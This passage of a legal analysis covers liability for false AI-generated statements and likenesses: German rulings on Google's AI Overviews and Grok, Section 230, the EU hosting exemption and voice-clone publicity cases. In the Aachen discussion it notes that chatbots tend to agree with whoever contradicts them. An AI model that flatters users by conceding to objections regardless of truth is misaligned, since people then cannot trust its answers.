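German law distinguishes two kinds of infringer. A direct infringer (*unmittelbarer Störer*) causes the harm by its own conduct. An indirect infringer (*mittelbarer Störer*) contributes to someone else's wrong, as a host or a conventional search engine may, and normally has to act only after a complaint. For search companies, the Federal Court of Justice distinguishes between making other people's content findable and adopting it as their own, judged from an average user's perspective. It has told lower courts to be cautious about finding adoption. Google argued that it was at most an indirect infringer because it only processed what third parties had written.

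LG München I held that Google was a direct infringer, partly because the overview did more than show links and short extracts, as a list of results does. It answered the question in its own words, sorted the material under headings that appeared on none of the linked pages, and finished with advice. The court put more weight on the fact that none of those pages connected the publisher with the dubious firms or accused it of changing its name to avoid being traced, as the overview did. Because Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms, the court attributed the result to Google.

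Google relied on two earlier rulings of the Federal Court of Justice. In 2018 that court held that a search engine need not check the pages it lists, because people need search engines to find anything online and an operator usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages. The operator has to act only when a specific complaint alerts it to an obvious violation. The Munich judges accepted this reasoning but found that it did not apply to AI Overviews. They held that people can do without the overviews, however convenient, because ordinary links already make the internet usable. They also found that Google can check an overview without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages it draws on.

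In the second ruling, from 2013, the Federal Court held that Google is in principle responsible for its autocomplete suggestions because its own program creates them, but has to check them only once it learns of a possible violation. The Munich judges replied that an AI Overview answers a question rather than suggesting one, as autocomplete does.

The court did not decide whether Google must check its overviews before anyone complains. It thought waiting for a complaint might be reasonable, but the publisher had complained twice, so the question did not affect the outcome. But it refused to limit Google's duty to obvious violations. This matters in practice because an operator can rarely tell at a glance that a stranger has no criminal record or that two companies are unconnected. Under the 2018 rule, Google could have left the text up on the ground that nothing was obviously wrong with it,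 which is roughly what it argued.

### Source links, the hosting exemption and the lack of anyone else to sue

Google also argued that sensible users see the links, understand that the text comes from other websites, and know not to trust AI blindly. The court applied a rule from press law, under which a newspaper is liable for a headline that can be understood by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. The overview made a complete statement with no hint that it might be unreliable, and readers being able to check a claim does not excuse whoever made it. The court added that if everyone had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. It did not have to decide whether a prominent warning beside the text would have helped Google, because it found none.

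The EU's Digital Services Act exempts hosting services from liability for users' material until they learn that it is illegal. Google could not use this exemption because the court had found that the words were Google's own. Even when the exemption applies, national courts can still order a service to end a violation, so it matters mostly when a victim seeks damages.

The court's last argument was that if Google won, some victims would have no one to sue. They could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the accusation. And if Google had to act only on obvious violations, they could not sue Google over a false statement that takes some investigation to disprove. This seems to me the best argument in the judgment, or at least the hardest to answer, but it only covers statements that the system itself made up.

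### The order, the costs and the appeal

The court forbade Google to repeat eight claims about the parent company and seven about the subsidiary, as they had appeared in the two overviews. Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each breach, and if it does not pay, its managers can in theory go to prison. The injunction is not limited to Germany. Google must pay 80% of the court costs, and the two claimants must pay 10% each.

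The claimants lost on two points. They objected to a claim that they worked with a debt collection agency, but it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and they had not shown it to be false. They also wanted to ban a sentence about selling subscriptions by dubious means, but neither overview contained it in that form, and readers could at most have inferred it.

Google argued that the case was pointless because the texts had disappeared. The court disagreed, since Google had not signed the undertaking and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the same claims again. This matters in AI cases because a false statement can disappear and return without anyone deciding that it should. In an unrelated trademark dispute about imitation perfumes, LG Berlin II (2026) noted that Google's AI features write a new text for every query, so an answer cannot be reliably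 reproduced. German courts usually read an injunction to cover later statements with the same core meaning, so rewording a claim should not take it outside the injunction. A new accusation about the same company would probably need a new order.

Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that Google said it would appeal and told reporters that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews are accurate. Abbas and colleagues report that Google has since appealed, but no decision seems to have come out yet. The case cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice in its present form, because appeals over interim injunctions end at the higher regional court under German procedure. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno expects the Federal Court to take up the question through a different case, in which the higher regional court in Hamm imposed a similar duty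 under unfair competition law and allowed an appeal.

German regional courts have so far agreed on false statements about identifiable people or organisations, but Vetrugno's view that the German courts are converging may be a little early. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful under competition law, but it dismissed the claim because the summary was not false, according to PPC Land. In the Berlin case, trademark and unfair competition claims both failed, according to kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II*.

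### The Hamburg order against xAI

On 23 September 2025, eight months before the Munich judgment, LG Hamburg (2025) issued a much shorter order against xAI. On 6 August, Grok's account on the social network X had publicly replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, and Grok wrote that Campact got a large share of its funds from the federal government. The reply cited a television news programme and parliamentary reports as sources. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and heise's *LG Hamburg* reports that private donations finance it.

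The judges found that the claim harmed Campact's reputation in its context, so xAI had to show that the claim was true. xAI had the chance to respond but did not address the point. It made no difference that a machine had written the reply. The court thought users would not discount the reply for that reason and might even give it extra weight, because Grok described its answers as based on facts. xAI had at least adopted the reply as its own by presenting it on an account it ran.

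The Hamburg court did not need to decide whether xAI had made the statement or adopted someone else's, because xAI was liable either way. That question took up most of the Munich judgment. The Hamburg court also did not have to deal with search engines, source links or the Digital Services Act. Its order is weaker authority than the Munich judgment because the reasons run to nine short paragraphs and xAI barely defended itself. The order may be more useful for showing how ordinary the case was. The judges applied the rules they would have applied to a newspaper, decided without an oral hearing, and set the value of the dispute at €10,000, which keeps court fees low.

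The order is also useful to Germans who want to sue a foreign company in Germany. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, the court based its jurisdiction on the post, which was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association, and not merely on the fact that people in Germany can use Grok. A German might find it harder to sue there over an answer in English, though victims in the EU can often sue where they have their centre of interests.

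### What carries over to individuals

The claimants in Munich and Hamburg were organisations. They have a personality right because the German constitution extends basic rights to companies and associations where the nature of the right allows. An organisation's right protects its standing as a business, an employer or an association, but lacks the core of human dignity that an individual's right has. An individual's claim should therefore be at least as strong. Individuals can also use data protection law, as Google pointed out in Munich when it argued that the publishers could not.

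In a third case, a court has already applied the Munich reasoning to a person. The claimant was a doctor who had been a professor and head of department at a university hospital until the end of June 2026. On 28 August a colleague told him about the results of searching for his name with the German word for suspension from work. Google's AI Mode, the part of its search engine that writes longer answers, attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits. Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?* adds that the criminal case was for sexual coercion. All of these events concerned another former professor.

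The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter of 15 September did not help either. On 24 September the regional court in Aachen banned all three versions of the text without first hearing Google. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that the court expressly relied on the Munich judgment and treated the answers as new statements by Google. The doctor supported his case with a sworn statement, and the judges already knew that the criminal proceedings had been against someone else.

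The court issued its order 27 days after the colleague's warning. James Keene alleges that Google was still describing him as a prisoner more than a year after he first complained, and his case has not yet reached the stage where an American court might act. The two cases are not fully comparable, because Keene is seeking a large sum of money and the doctor asked only for the statements to stop. But stopping them quickly may matter more than money to a hospital doctor looking for his next job.

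The Aachen court's reasoning is doubtful on one point. It thought Google could easily have checked the text, because Google's own AI would have found the statements false if shown the doctor's objections. But chatbots tend to agree with people who contradict them, so someone who objected to a true statement might have got the same result. The Munich court suggested comparing the text with the pages it is supposed to summarise, which is a much better test and would probably also have favoured the doctor.

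Like the Munich judgment, the Aachen order does not establish that a company is liable from the moment its system first displays a false statement. The judges put weight on the fact that the doctor had told Google twice and Google had refused to act. Someone who wants to use these rulings should therefore complain first, as in the United States. Löffel Abrar also recommends repeating the search several times to show that the falsehood recurs. Acting quickly also matters, because a court may refuse an interim order to someone who has waited too long.

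An individual seeking damages must still prove fault. Google's refusal to act on a detailed complaint looks like good evidence of negligence, at least for harm done after the complaint, but the courts in the German cases have not decided this. Loss may be harder to prove. The publisher could presumably count lost customers, but a doctor who is never invited to an interview may not know why.

### English, Canadian and Australian libel law

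Common-law countries outside the United States never adopted the actual malice rule. In England, the traditional rule is that whoever publishes a defamatory statement is liable for it, even if the mistake was innocent. In the leading case, from 1910, a newspaper had printed a humorous sketch about an invented churchwarden called Artemus Jones, who was in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. A real barrister of that name sued and won £1,750, although the newspaper insisted that it had made the character up. The case is a good precedent for AI hallucinations because the newspaper also produced a plausible sentence about a name without a real person in mind.

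A claimant in England has to show that the statement was defamatory, referred to him or her, and reached someone else. The law presumes that the statement was false, so the defendant has to prove it true. Canadian law is similar and also presumes damage. Other defences are available, but they suit human publishers better than AI systems. For example, an English defendant may rely on a reasonable belief that publication was in the public interest, which is hard to do if nobody considered publishing the sentence. A more practical option is the English procedure that lets a publisher that did not know the statement was false offer a correction, an apology and compensation.

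Since the Defamation Act 2013, a claimant in England must also prove that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to reputation. A business must show serious financial loss. The UK Supreme Court held in 2019 that judges should look at the statement's actual effect and not only at how bad the words sound. Most Australian states adopted a serious harm test in 2021. Mark Walters would have lost under this test, as he did under the fault rules, because the only person who read ChatGPT's statement about him did not believe it. A man whose concert was cancelled over an invented sex crime would have little trouble meeting it.

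The companies might instead argue that they are not publishers. An English judge held in 2009 that Google had not published the short extracts in its search results, because an automated process produced them without human input. Canada's Supreme Court held in 2011 that linking to a page does not by itself publish it, and Australia's High Court ruled similarly on Google's search links in 2022. The English ruling is the most useful to an AI company, since no human chooses a chatbot's words either. But in all three cases somebody else had written the offending words. A court that followed the Munich reasoning would say that an AI Overview is different because nobody else wrote it.

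Courts have not yet properly tested any of this. Ashley MacIsaac's claim against Google in Ontario was a promising test, but he withdrew it before any ruling. According to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026), he alleged that Google's AI summary described him as convicted of sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and as listed on the national sex offender registry. He would not have had to prove that Google was careless.

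In Australia, Brian Hood, the mayor of a rural shire, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had said he was jailed for bribery that he had in fact helped to expose. He later dropped the plan. In Ireland, the broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft after its news portal put his photograph beside a story about another broadcaster's trial for sexual misconduct. Because that case is about a wrong picture, it would not necessarily settle who is responsible for a sentence that a chatbot writes.

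The SPEECH Act, a 2010 US law, stops US courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that do not meet American free speech standards. The law matters little in cases against Google, which has offices and money in most countries, but it could make a foreign judgment against a small American developer nearly worthless.

### Is it fair to treat the output as the company's own speech?

Google objects mainly that the German rulings make it the author of sentences that nobody at Google wrote, read or believed. A newspaper can check an article before printing it, but a search company answers too many questions a day to read each answer first. If the company were liable for every answer from the moment it appeared, it might stop writing about people and small businesses.

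Under the German approach, whoever controls AI output is responsible for it. Google chose to put generated text above its search results and profits from it, and only Google can change how it works. The burden on the company is also limited, because an injunction requires no payment to the victim and a court can fine the company only if it is at fault for breaching the order. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered nothing to support this. I doubt liability would do so as long as companies have to act only after a specific complaint.

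The Munich court was less convincing on free speech. It treated the overview as Google's own statement when deciding who was liable, but gave it less protection than a human opinion because an algorithm has no convictions. The weaker protection makes little difference when the text is false, because false factual claims deserve little protection whoever makes them. It could matter more for a harsh but fair summary of a company's record. An injunction against such a summary would hurt readers most, and the court did not weigh their interest.

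Vetrugno argues that every business whose generative AI interacts with the public must be responsible for the output, which goes further than the cases do. All three rulings concern text that a company displayed in its own search engine or posted on its own public account. A user who asks a chatbot to draft a nasty letter about a neighbour and then sends it has made his own choice, and these rulings do not require a court to ignore that.

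Accurate summaries of false sources are a harder problem. If a newspaper wrongly reports that a man has a conviction and an AI Overview repeats the claim, he can sue the newspaper, so the argument that he would otherwise have nobody to sue doesn't apply. But the overview would still state the claim in its own words. The Munich judges held Google responsible even for complaints that might have come from customer reviews, because it had turned them into its own statements, which suggests that they would hold it responsible here too. I think the older rule for search engines would be fairer here. It requires the company to act once someone tells it about an error, though I would drop the requirement that the error be obvious.

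## Do platform immunity rules protect AI companies?

Platform immunity rules probably do not protect an AI company when its own model wrote the false words, although no American appeals court seems to have decided the question. The main rules are Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 and the hosting exemption in the EU's Digital Services Act. Both can still protect a social network when a user posts an AI fake on it. The answer is less clear when a source or a user supplied part of the content and the model supplied the rest.

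### What Section 230 covers

Under Section 230(c)(1), a court cannot treat an online service, or anyone who uses one, as "the publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Facebook is therefore immune from a defamation claim over a user's post, but the user who wrote it is not, and Facebook has no immunity for its own press releases.

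The immunity does not depend on how well the service behaved. In 1997 a federal appeals court applied it to America Online, although the victim of fake posts said the company had been slow to remove them after he complained. Most courts have followed that ruling. If Section 230 covered AI Overviews, James Keene's three complaints to Google would not affect the company's immunity.

A service loses its immunity if it helps to create the content. The usual test comes from a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a site for finding housemates. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a service becomes a content provider itself if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. For example, a service can correct a user's spelling and keep its immunity, but it loses immunity if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that somebody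 did not steal a painting, because that edit turns a harmless message into a libel.

### Is a generative model a neutral tool?

The best argument for immunity builds on cases about recommendation algorithms. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit held that a social network was immune for recommending discussion groups because its software treated all groups alike. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* relies on this ruling and similar ones to argue that Section 230 extends to generative AI. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, add that generated content depends on what the user types, and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. Immunity might also keep AI companies from being overcautious. Congress protected online services partly for this reason, since they cannot check millions of messages and would remove too many if they were liable for every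 one.

The best reply is that in the recommendation cases, other people had written everything the service recommended. Crowell & Moring's own account of a ruling for Facebook includes the condition that Facebook "did not create the content itself", whereas a language model does create its content. AI companies may argue that a chatbot only remixes its training data. *Defamation by chatbot*, a Daily Journal article by one of Robby Starbuck's lawyers, answers that this argument should fail when the falsehood did not exist before the chatbot produced it. A newspaper columnist is also the author of her column even though she learned her words from other people's writing.

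Many specialists accept this reply. Law professors Volokh and Bambauer (2026) think Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the section, shares this view. However, a legislator's later opinion does not bind a court.

In March 2026, California judge Richard Seeborg accepted much the same reasoning when he refused to dismiss *Bouck v. Meta* under Section 230. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Investors had bought nearly worthless shares in a Chinese company after clicking on fraudulent Facebook and Instagram advertisements, at least 86 versions of which featured Savita Subramanian, a well-known Bank of America analyst. The investors alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that rewrites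 an advertiser's text and alters its images with generative AI. When a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about earning 10% a week, it added new lines, including one about no longer living "paycheck to paycheck". Seeborg held that scammers might have inspired such language but that it was "still the creation of Meta".

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*. Scammers had used the plaintiffs' likenesses in similar advertisements, but the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, not that its AI had helped make them. Goldman (2026) writes in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that Seeborg considered the distribution tools neutral. Anyone who appears in a deepfake advertisement should therefore try to find out whether the platform's own tools helped produce it, which may be difficult before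 discovery.

*Bouck* is fairly weak authority because it is one trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations, and the investors lost in June. To get past Section 230, they had argued that Meta's own false statements led them to buy shares, but a federal statute bars most state-law class actions of that kind. Defamation plaintiffs would not face that statute, but they could get past Section 230 and still lose on fault or damages. Baran and colleagues point out that Seeborg could have found only that Meta contributed materially to the advertisements. By treating Meta as the advertisements' creator, he exposed it to direct claims, some of which require no proof of knowledge or intent.

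### A false biography, a summary and an edited photograph

Suppose a user types only a woman's name into a chatbot, and it invents a fraud conviction for her that appears on no website. No other content provider supplied the accusation, so Section 230 should not apply. Keene's case seems similar, since the Wikipedia page that Google cited did not contain the false statements.

It is harder to say whether Section 230 protects an AI summary that accurately repeats a newspaper's libel. Under the *Roommates.com* test, the company can argue that everything unlawful in the summary came from the newspaper and that the model only rephrased it. In 2016 another appeals court held Google immune for a search extract that ran a man's name together with the words "indecency with a child", which came from a different case on the same page. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested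 that Section 230 would not protect AI chatbots, as GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI* recalls. But he distinguished writing something new from choosing or digesting what others wrote, and a summary arguably does the latter.

On the other hand, Google copied the words in that search extract, whereas it generates new ones for an AI Overview. A journalist who rewrote another paper's libel for a news site would be responsible for her version. A court could reasonably decide either way. However, the company should lose its immunity if the summary goes further than the source, for example by turning an accusation into a conviction, because that changes the meaning much as deleting the word "not" would.

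The user contributes more when editing an image, for example by uploading a colleague's photograph and asking for a version in which the colleague is naked or in handcuffs. Because the user chose the victim and the idea, the company can compare itself to the maker of a paintbrush. But the model makes the false image, including the naked body or handcuffs that may make the picture unlawful. *Bouck* favours the victim on this point. More than one person can also be responsible "in part" for the same content, so the user's role does not make the company immune.

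Reason quotes Goldman's suggestion that courts might come to treat the model and the user as co-creators, a status without clear precedent. It also quotes Miers, who finds it hard to justify liability when a company had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them. That is a good reason to find the company not at fault, but not to grant immunity, which also protects careless services.

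Treating the AI company as the content provider may protect people who repost what its chatbot says. Section 230 protects users too, and in 2006 California's Supreme Court held that a woman who had reposted someone else's article online was immune. Someone who copies a chatbot's false claim of a criminal conviction into a Facebook post might argue that the AI company provided the information. If that argument succeeded and the AI company were also immune, the victim would have nobody to sue.

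### What the companies have argued instead

AI companies have made little use of Section 230 in the leading cases about false chatbot statements. Google relied on other arguments in *Starbuck*, and Adams's opinion does not mention the statute. OpenAI won *Walters* without it. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's April survey, finds that many disputes over conversational AI depend on product design, negligence or defamation, not on Section 230. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for AI.

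The companies may expect to lose. They may also want to avoid a precedent that their models' output is their own content, or to keep open the argument that the output is their own constitutionally protected speech. That argument would be awkward to combine with a claim that somebody else provided the output.

Governments can face a similar difficulty. xAI is challenging a Minnesota law against AI tools that undress people in photographs, and its complaint describes Grok's output as "images and videos that users create". The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) uses this description to argue that Grok is only a tool and that xAI has no speech of its own at stake. It even cites the Ninth Circuit's 2019 ruling on recommendations. The argument may help the state defend its law, but a woman suing xAI over a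 fake nude would want a court to find that xAI helped to create the image.

Such a case may come soon. Three Tennessee teenagers are suing xAI in California over sexual images they say Grok made from their photographs. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes the suit as a possible test of Section 230. A California judge has also refused to pause a proposed class action by women over Grok deepfakes or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

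If xAI invokes Section 230 there and loses, it will probably have to wait to appeal. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal a ruling that denies it immunity. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the decision misguided because services will find it harder to get lawsuits dismissed early. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) is equally critical. Victims of AI fakes will benefit because they can demand internal records while the company waits, but an authoritative answer on whether Section 230 protects AI companies will take longer.

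Congress could settle the question. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which failed in the Senate after Senator Ted Cruz objected (Fortune, 2025). The bill would have removed immunity from any claim involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. This was broader than necessary, because a social network that used AI to translate a user's post might have lost its protection for the post. A clause making whoever operates a model a provider of its output would be enough.

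A newer bill, proposed in 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. Another, from Senators Lindsey Graham and Durbin, would repeal Section 230 altogether after two years. Neither appears close to passing, and both will lapse if they aren't enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Publicity claims may escape Section 230

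Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property", so a platform cannot use it as a defense against a federal copyright or trademark claim. Appeals courts disagree about whether this exception also covers state right-of-publicity laws.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the publisher of an adult magazine sued companies that provided web hosting and payment services to sites with allegedly stolen pictures of its models. The Ninth Circuit held that "intellectual property" in Section 230 means only federal intellectual property. State laws vary widely, and the judges thought exposing online services to all of them would defeat the purpose of the immunity.

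*Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion. Karen Hepp, a television presenter in Philadelphia, found that a security camera picture of her, taken in a shop without her knowledge, had appeared in online advertisements, including one for a dating service on Facebook. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held 2–1 that "any law" includes state law. It also held that Pennsylvania's publicity statute counts as intellectual property law because it protects the commercial value of a person's identity, much as a trademark protects a brand. The judges limited their ruling to that statute.

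The interpretation in *Hepp* fits the text better, because Section 230 expressly mentions federal law in other places where Congress meant only federal law. But *Perfect 10* binds federal courts in California, where many of the largest AI companies and social networks have their headquarters. Finkelstein and Kolsky's *AI wants your name, image and likeness* states the Californian rule when it says that social media companies are immune from publicity claims over users' content. A plaintiff can usually sue a company where it is incorporated, which for many technology companies is Delaware, but terms of service often require users to sue in California.

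A woman in Philadelphia whose face appears in a fake advertisement might therefore be able to sue Facebook over the picture for using her likeness but not for defamation. The wording of a state's law also matters. In 2023 a federal judge in New York held that Section 230 barred a model's claims against online retailers because the state's likeness statute protects privacy, not property. These differences matter most for companies that host other people's fakes, because a company whose own AI model made the fake may have no immunity.

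### The EU's hosting exemption

A hosting service that learns that a user's material is illegal keeps the EU exemption only if it removes the material quickly. When a victim seeks damages, the same condition applies if the service knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. A sufficiently precise complaint can give the service this knowledge. The service does not have to monitor everything its users post.

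The exemption also requires the service to play a passive role. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that eBay could not rely on it for offers that eBay had helped sellers to present better or promote. A tool that writes its customers' advertisements does much more than that. The exemption does not cover information that the service itself provides, which is why it failed in Munich. It probably would not cover an AI company's faithful summary of a newspaper article either, because the newspaper never asked the company to store one. The edited photograph is less clear, since a user requested it. But the model made the alteration, so the company did more than store what the user gave it. If the user then posts the picture on a social network, the network can still claim the exemption for hosting the post.

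American and European rules differ most once a platform receives a complaint. Under the EU rules, and similar ones that the UK kept after Brexit, TikTok could have lost its exemption from liability after the first complaint about David Taylor-Robinson's fake supplement videos, if that complaint made the illegality clear enough. In the United States, TikTok would have remained immune from a defamation claim however often he complained. American states cannot easily impose a similar duty to remove fakes. A federal judge held that a California law requiring platforms to take down election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report violated Section 230, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*.

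Suing under a different area of law also helps Europeans less, because the exemption covers defamation, personality rights and intellectual property alike. Data protection has been the main exception since December 2025, when the Court of Justice ruled in *Russmedia* that a website that is itself responsible for processing personal data cannot use the exemption to avoid its data protection duties.

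## Can the right of publicity stop AI copies of a face or voice?

The right of publicity can stop AI copies of a face or voice that advertise or sell something, and in a few states it can stop other copies too. It comes mostly from state law, so its reach depends on where the victim can sue. Claimants must show that someone used their identity without permission, but they generally don't have to show that the portrayal was false or that the defendant acted with actual malice, which makes the right attractive to celebrities. Few courts have applied it to AI products yet. In the leading case, two voice actors persuaded a New York judge in 2025 that a 1903 law covers AI clones of their voices.

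### From the Kodak camera to baseball cards

Goodyear's *Dignity and Deepfakes* traces the right of publicity to public alarm over the portable camera, which Kodak first sold in 1888, and over newspapers eager to print its photos. In 1890 the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued in the Harvard Law Review for a "right to privacy". They were much more concerned about distress than about lost income.

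The first important cases were about advertisements. The Franklin Mills flour company put Abigail Roberson's portrait on 25,000 advertising prints without asking her. New York's highest court rejected her claim in 1902, saying that any remedy had to come from the legislature. After a public outcry, the legislature passed a law the next year that New Yorkers still rely on. It bans using a living person's name, picture or (since a later amendment) voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Georgia's Supreme Court recognised a similar right without a statute in 1905, and by 1940 fourteen states had such a right.

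These laws protected people from unwanted exposure but did little for those who wanted to be paid for exposure. In 1953, a federal appeals court in New York decided a dispute between two chewing gum companies, Haelan and Topps, over baseball players' photographs. Haelan had bought exclusive permission to print them on its cards, and Topps had signed some of the same players. If a player's only right was to be protected from distress, he could sell Haelan no more than a promise not to sue. The court held that he also had a "right of publicity" in the commercial value of his photograph. He could grant it exclusively to one company, which could then enforce it against a rival.

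*Haelan* made a personal grievance into an interest that could be bought and sold. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1977, in its only decision on the right of publicity, which concerned a television station that had broadcast a human cannonball's entire act. The Court compared the right to patent and copyright, and wrote that the claim had "little to do with protecting feelings or reputation". Goodyear searched a legal database and found 227 decisions that mentioned the right of publicity close to the words "intellectual property", of which only eleven mentioned dignity.

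### What a claimant must prove, and who cannot

In most states, a claimant must show that the defendant used the claimant's identity for its own advantage without consent, and that this caused an injury. Some states treat this as the same claim as the privacy tort of appropriation, and others separate the two.

The audience must be able to recognise the claimant, but the copy need not be exact. In 2018 New York's highest court accepted that a computer-generated character can be someone's "portrait". But the actress Lindsay Lohan lost her case over the video game Grand Theft Auto V, because the character was a generic young woman and not recognisably her. When Bette Midler sued Ford over an advertisement that used a singer who imitated her voice, the court let her claim go ahead.

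Advertising and merchandise easily satisfy the second requirement. In New York, a successful claimant can get an injunction and damages, and a jury may add punitive damages if the defendant acted knowingly.

Pennsylvania's statute, which helped Karen Hepp in her case against Facebook, is one of those that protect only an identity with a market value. That value must come from an investment of time, effort and money, so the law covers a television presenter but probably not a schoolteacher. Georgia's Supreme Court, by contrast, held in a 1982 case about plastic busts of Martin Luther King that the right protects private citizens as well as entertainers and public figures.

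A larger group of people lose out because the fakes of them aren't used to sell anything. New York's statute does not help a pupil whose classmates share a fake nude of them, or the union leader whose replica told members to vote against his own deal. California's judge-made right is broader because it covers use for the defendant's advantage, "commercially or otherwise". Goodyear thinks revenge or sexual gratification should count as an advantage, but in most states a victim of such a fake would take a considerable risk by relying on this claim alone.

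### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York. In 2019 and 2020, anonymous buyers hired them through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. Sage's buyer told her she was reading test scripts for radio advertisements and that the recordings would be used only internally. Lehrman's buyer promised to use his recordings only for research. Sage received $400 and Lehrman received $1,200.

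In July 2023 the two actors heard a podcast episode about the Hollywood strikes, partly narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. The narration came from Lovo, which sells text-to-speech software. Lovo had offered subscribers his voice as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman". When their lawyers complained, Lovo replied that it had permission, that the voices hardly sold, and that it had removed both voices. The actors say the voices remained available.

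They sued in May 2024, and Lovo asked the court to dismiss all their claims. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025), Judge Oetken dismissed some and let others go ahead.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York's likeness statute | Went ahead | The statute lists "voice", and listeners could recognise the clones |
| Breach of contract | Went ahead | The buyers had agreed in writing to limit the use |
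| New York consumer protection law | Went ahead | Lovo promised subscribers full commercial rights that it could not give |
| Copyright in Sage's own recording | Went ahead | Lovo allegedly played part of it to investors |
| Copyright, use in AI training | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Copyright, the cloned voices | Dismissed | The law permits imitation of recorded sounds |
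| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The voices were the actors' product, not their brand |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and showed no recoverable loss |

The copyright claim over the clones failed because the Copyright Act expressly allows new recordings that imitate an old one, however closely. The clones spoke new words, so they copied none of the sounds that the actors had registered.

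Trademark law protects signs that tell buyers where a product comes from. Celebrities can use it against false endorsements, and Oetken saw no reason to exclude voices. But Lehrman's and Sage's clients pay for the sound of their voices, so the voices are the product and don't identify its source. The judge relied on a 1990 case in which Babe Ruth's daughters failed to stop a calendar containing photographs of him, because the pictures showed what was in the calendar, not where it came from. Oetken also considered a new actor whose natural voice happened to resemble Lehrman's. If trademark law protected Lehrman's voice, he could sue that actor too, since infringement requires no intent.

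New York's likeness statute fitted much better. Oetken rejected Lovo's argument that the state's separate 2020 law on digital replicas of dead performers meant the older statute must leave out replicas of the living. New York's courts had already treated computer-generated images as portraits, he reasoned, so legislators had no need to repeat the point. Selling the clones under invented names did not help Lovo either, since the statute protects voices as well as names.

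In New York, a claimant must sue within one year of first publication. This nearly caused the actors trouble, because Lovo had publicised the clones well over a year before they sued. But a new publication restarts that period, and the software kept producing new clips. Someone who finds a single fake advertisement that has been online for two years may be too late to sue.

In his consumer protection ruling, Oetken reasoned that Lovo's subscribers might themselves be liable to the actors under the likeness statute, even though Lovo had told them they could use its voices commercially. A small business that buys a cloned voice for an advertisement could therefore face a claim from an actor it has never heard of, although it would have its own grievance against the supplier.

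The decision comes from one trial judge, who had to assume the allegations were true, and Lovo raised no First Amendment defence. Lovo was also an unusually easy target, because it sold a clone of each actor as a separate product and had boasted about how closely its clones matched the originals. A company whose tool clones any voice users upload could answer that the user chose the voice and made the clone.

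### Tennessee's law on AI tools

Tennessee has tried to hold toolmakers directly liable. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), known as the ELVIS Act, took effect on 1 July 2024. It replaced a 1984 law that legislators had passed mainly to ensure that Elvis Presley's publicity rights survived his death, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's guide *Tennessee*. The new law defines "voice" to include a simulation and creates three kinds of liability.

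The first is the traditional one, for knowingly using someone's identity in advertising, sales or fundraising. The second applies to anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise it. It can cover a malicious fake even if the fake earns nothing. The third applies to anyone who distributes an algorithm, software or other tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce the likeness of "a particular, identifiable individual", knowing that the person has not authorised it. A violation can also be a misdemeanour.

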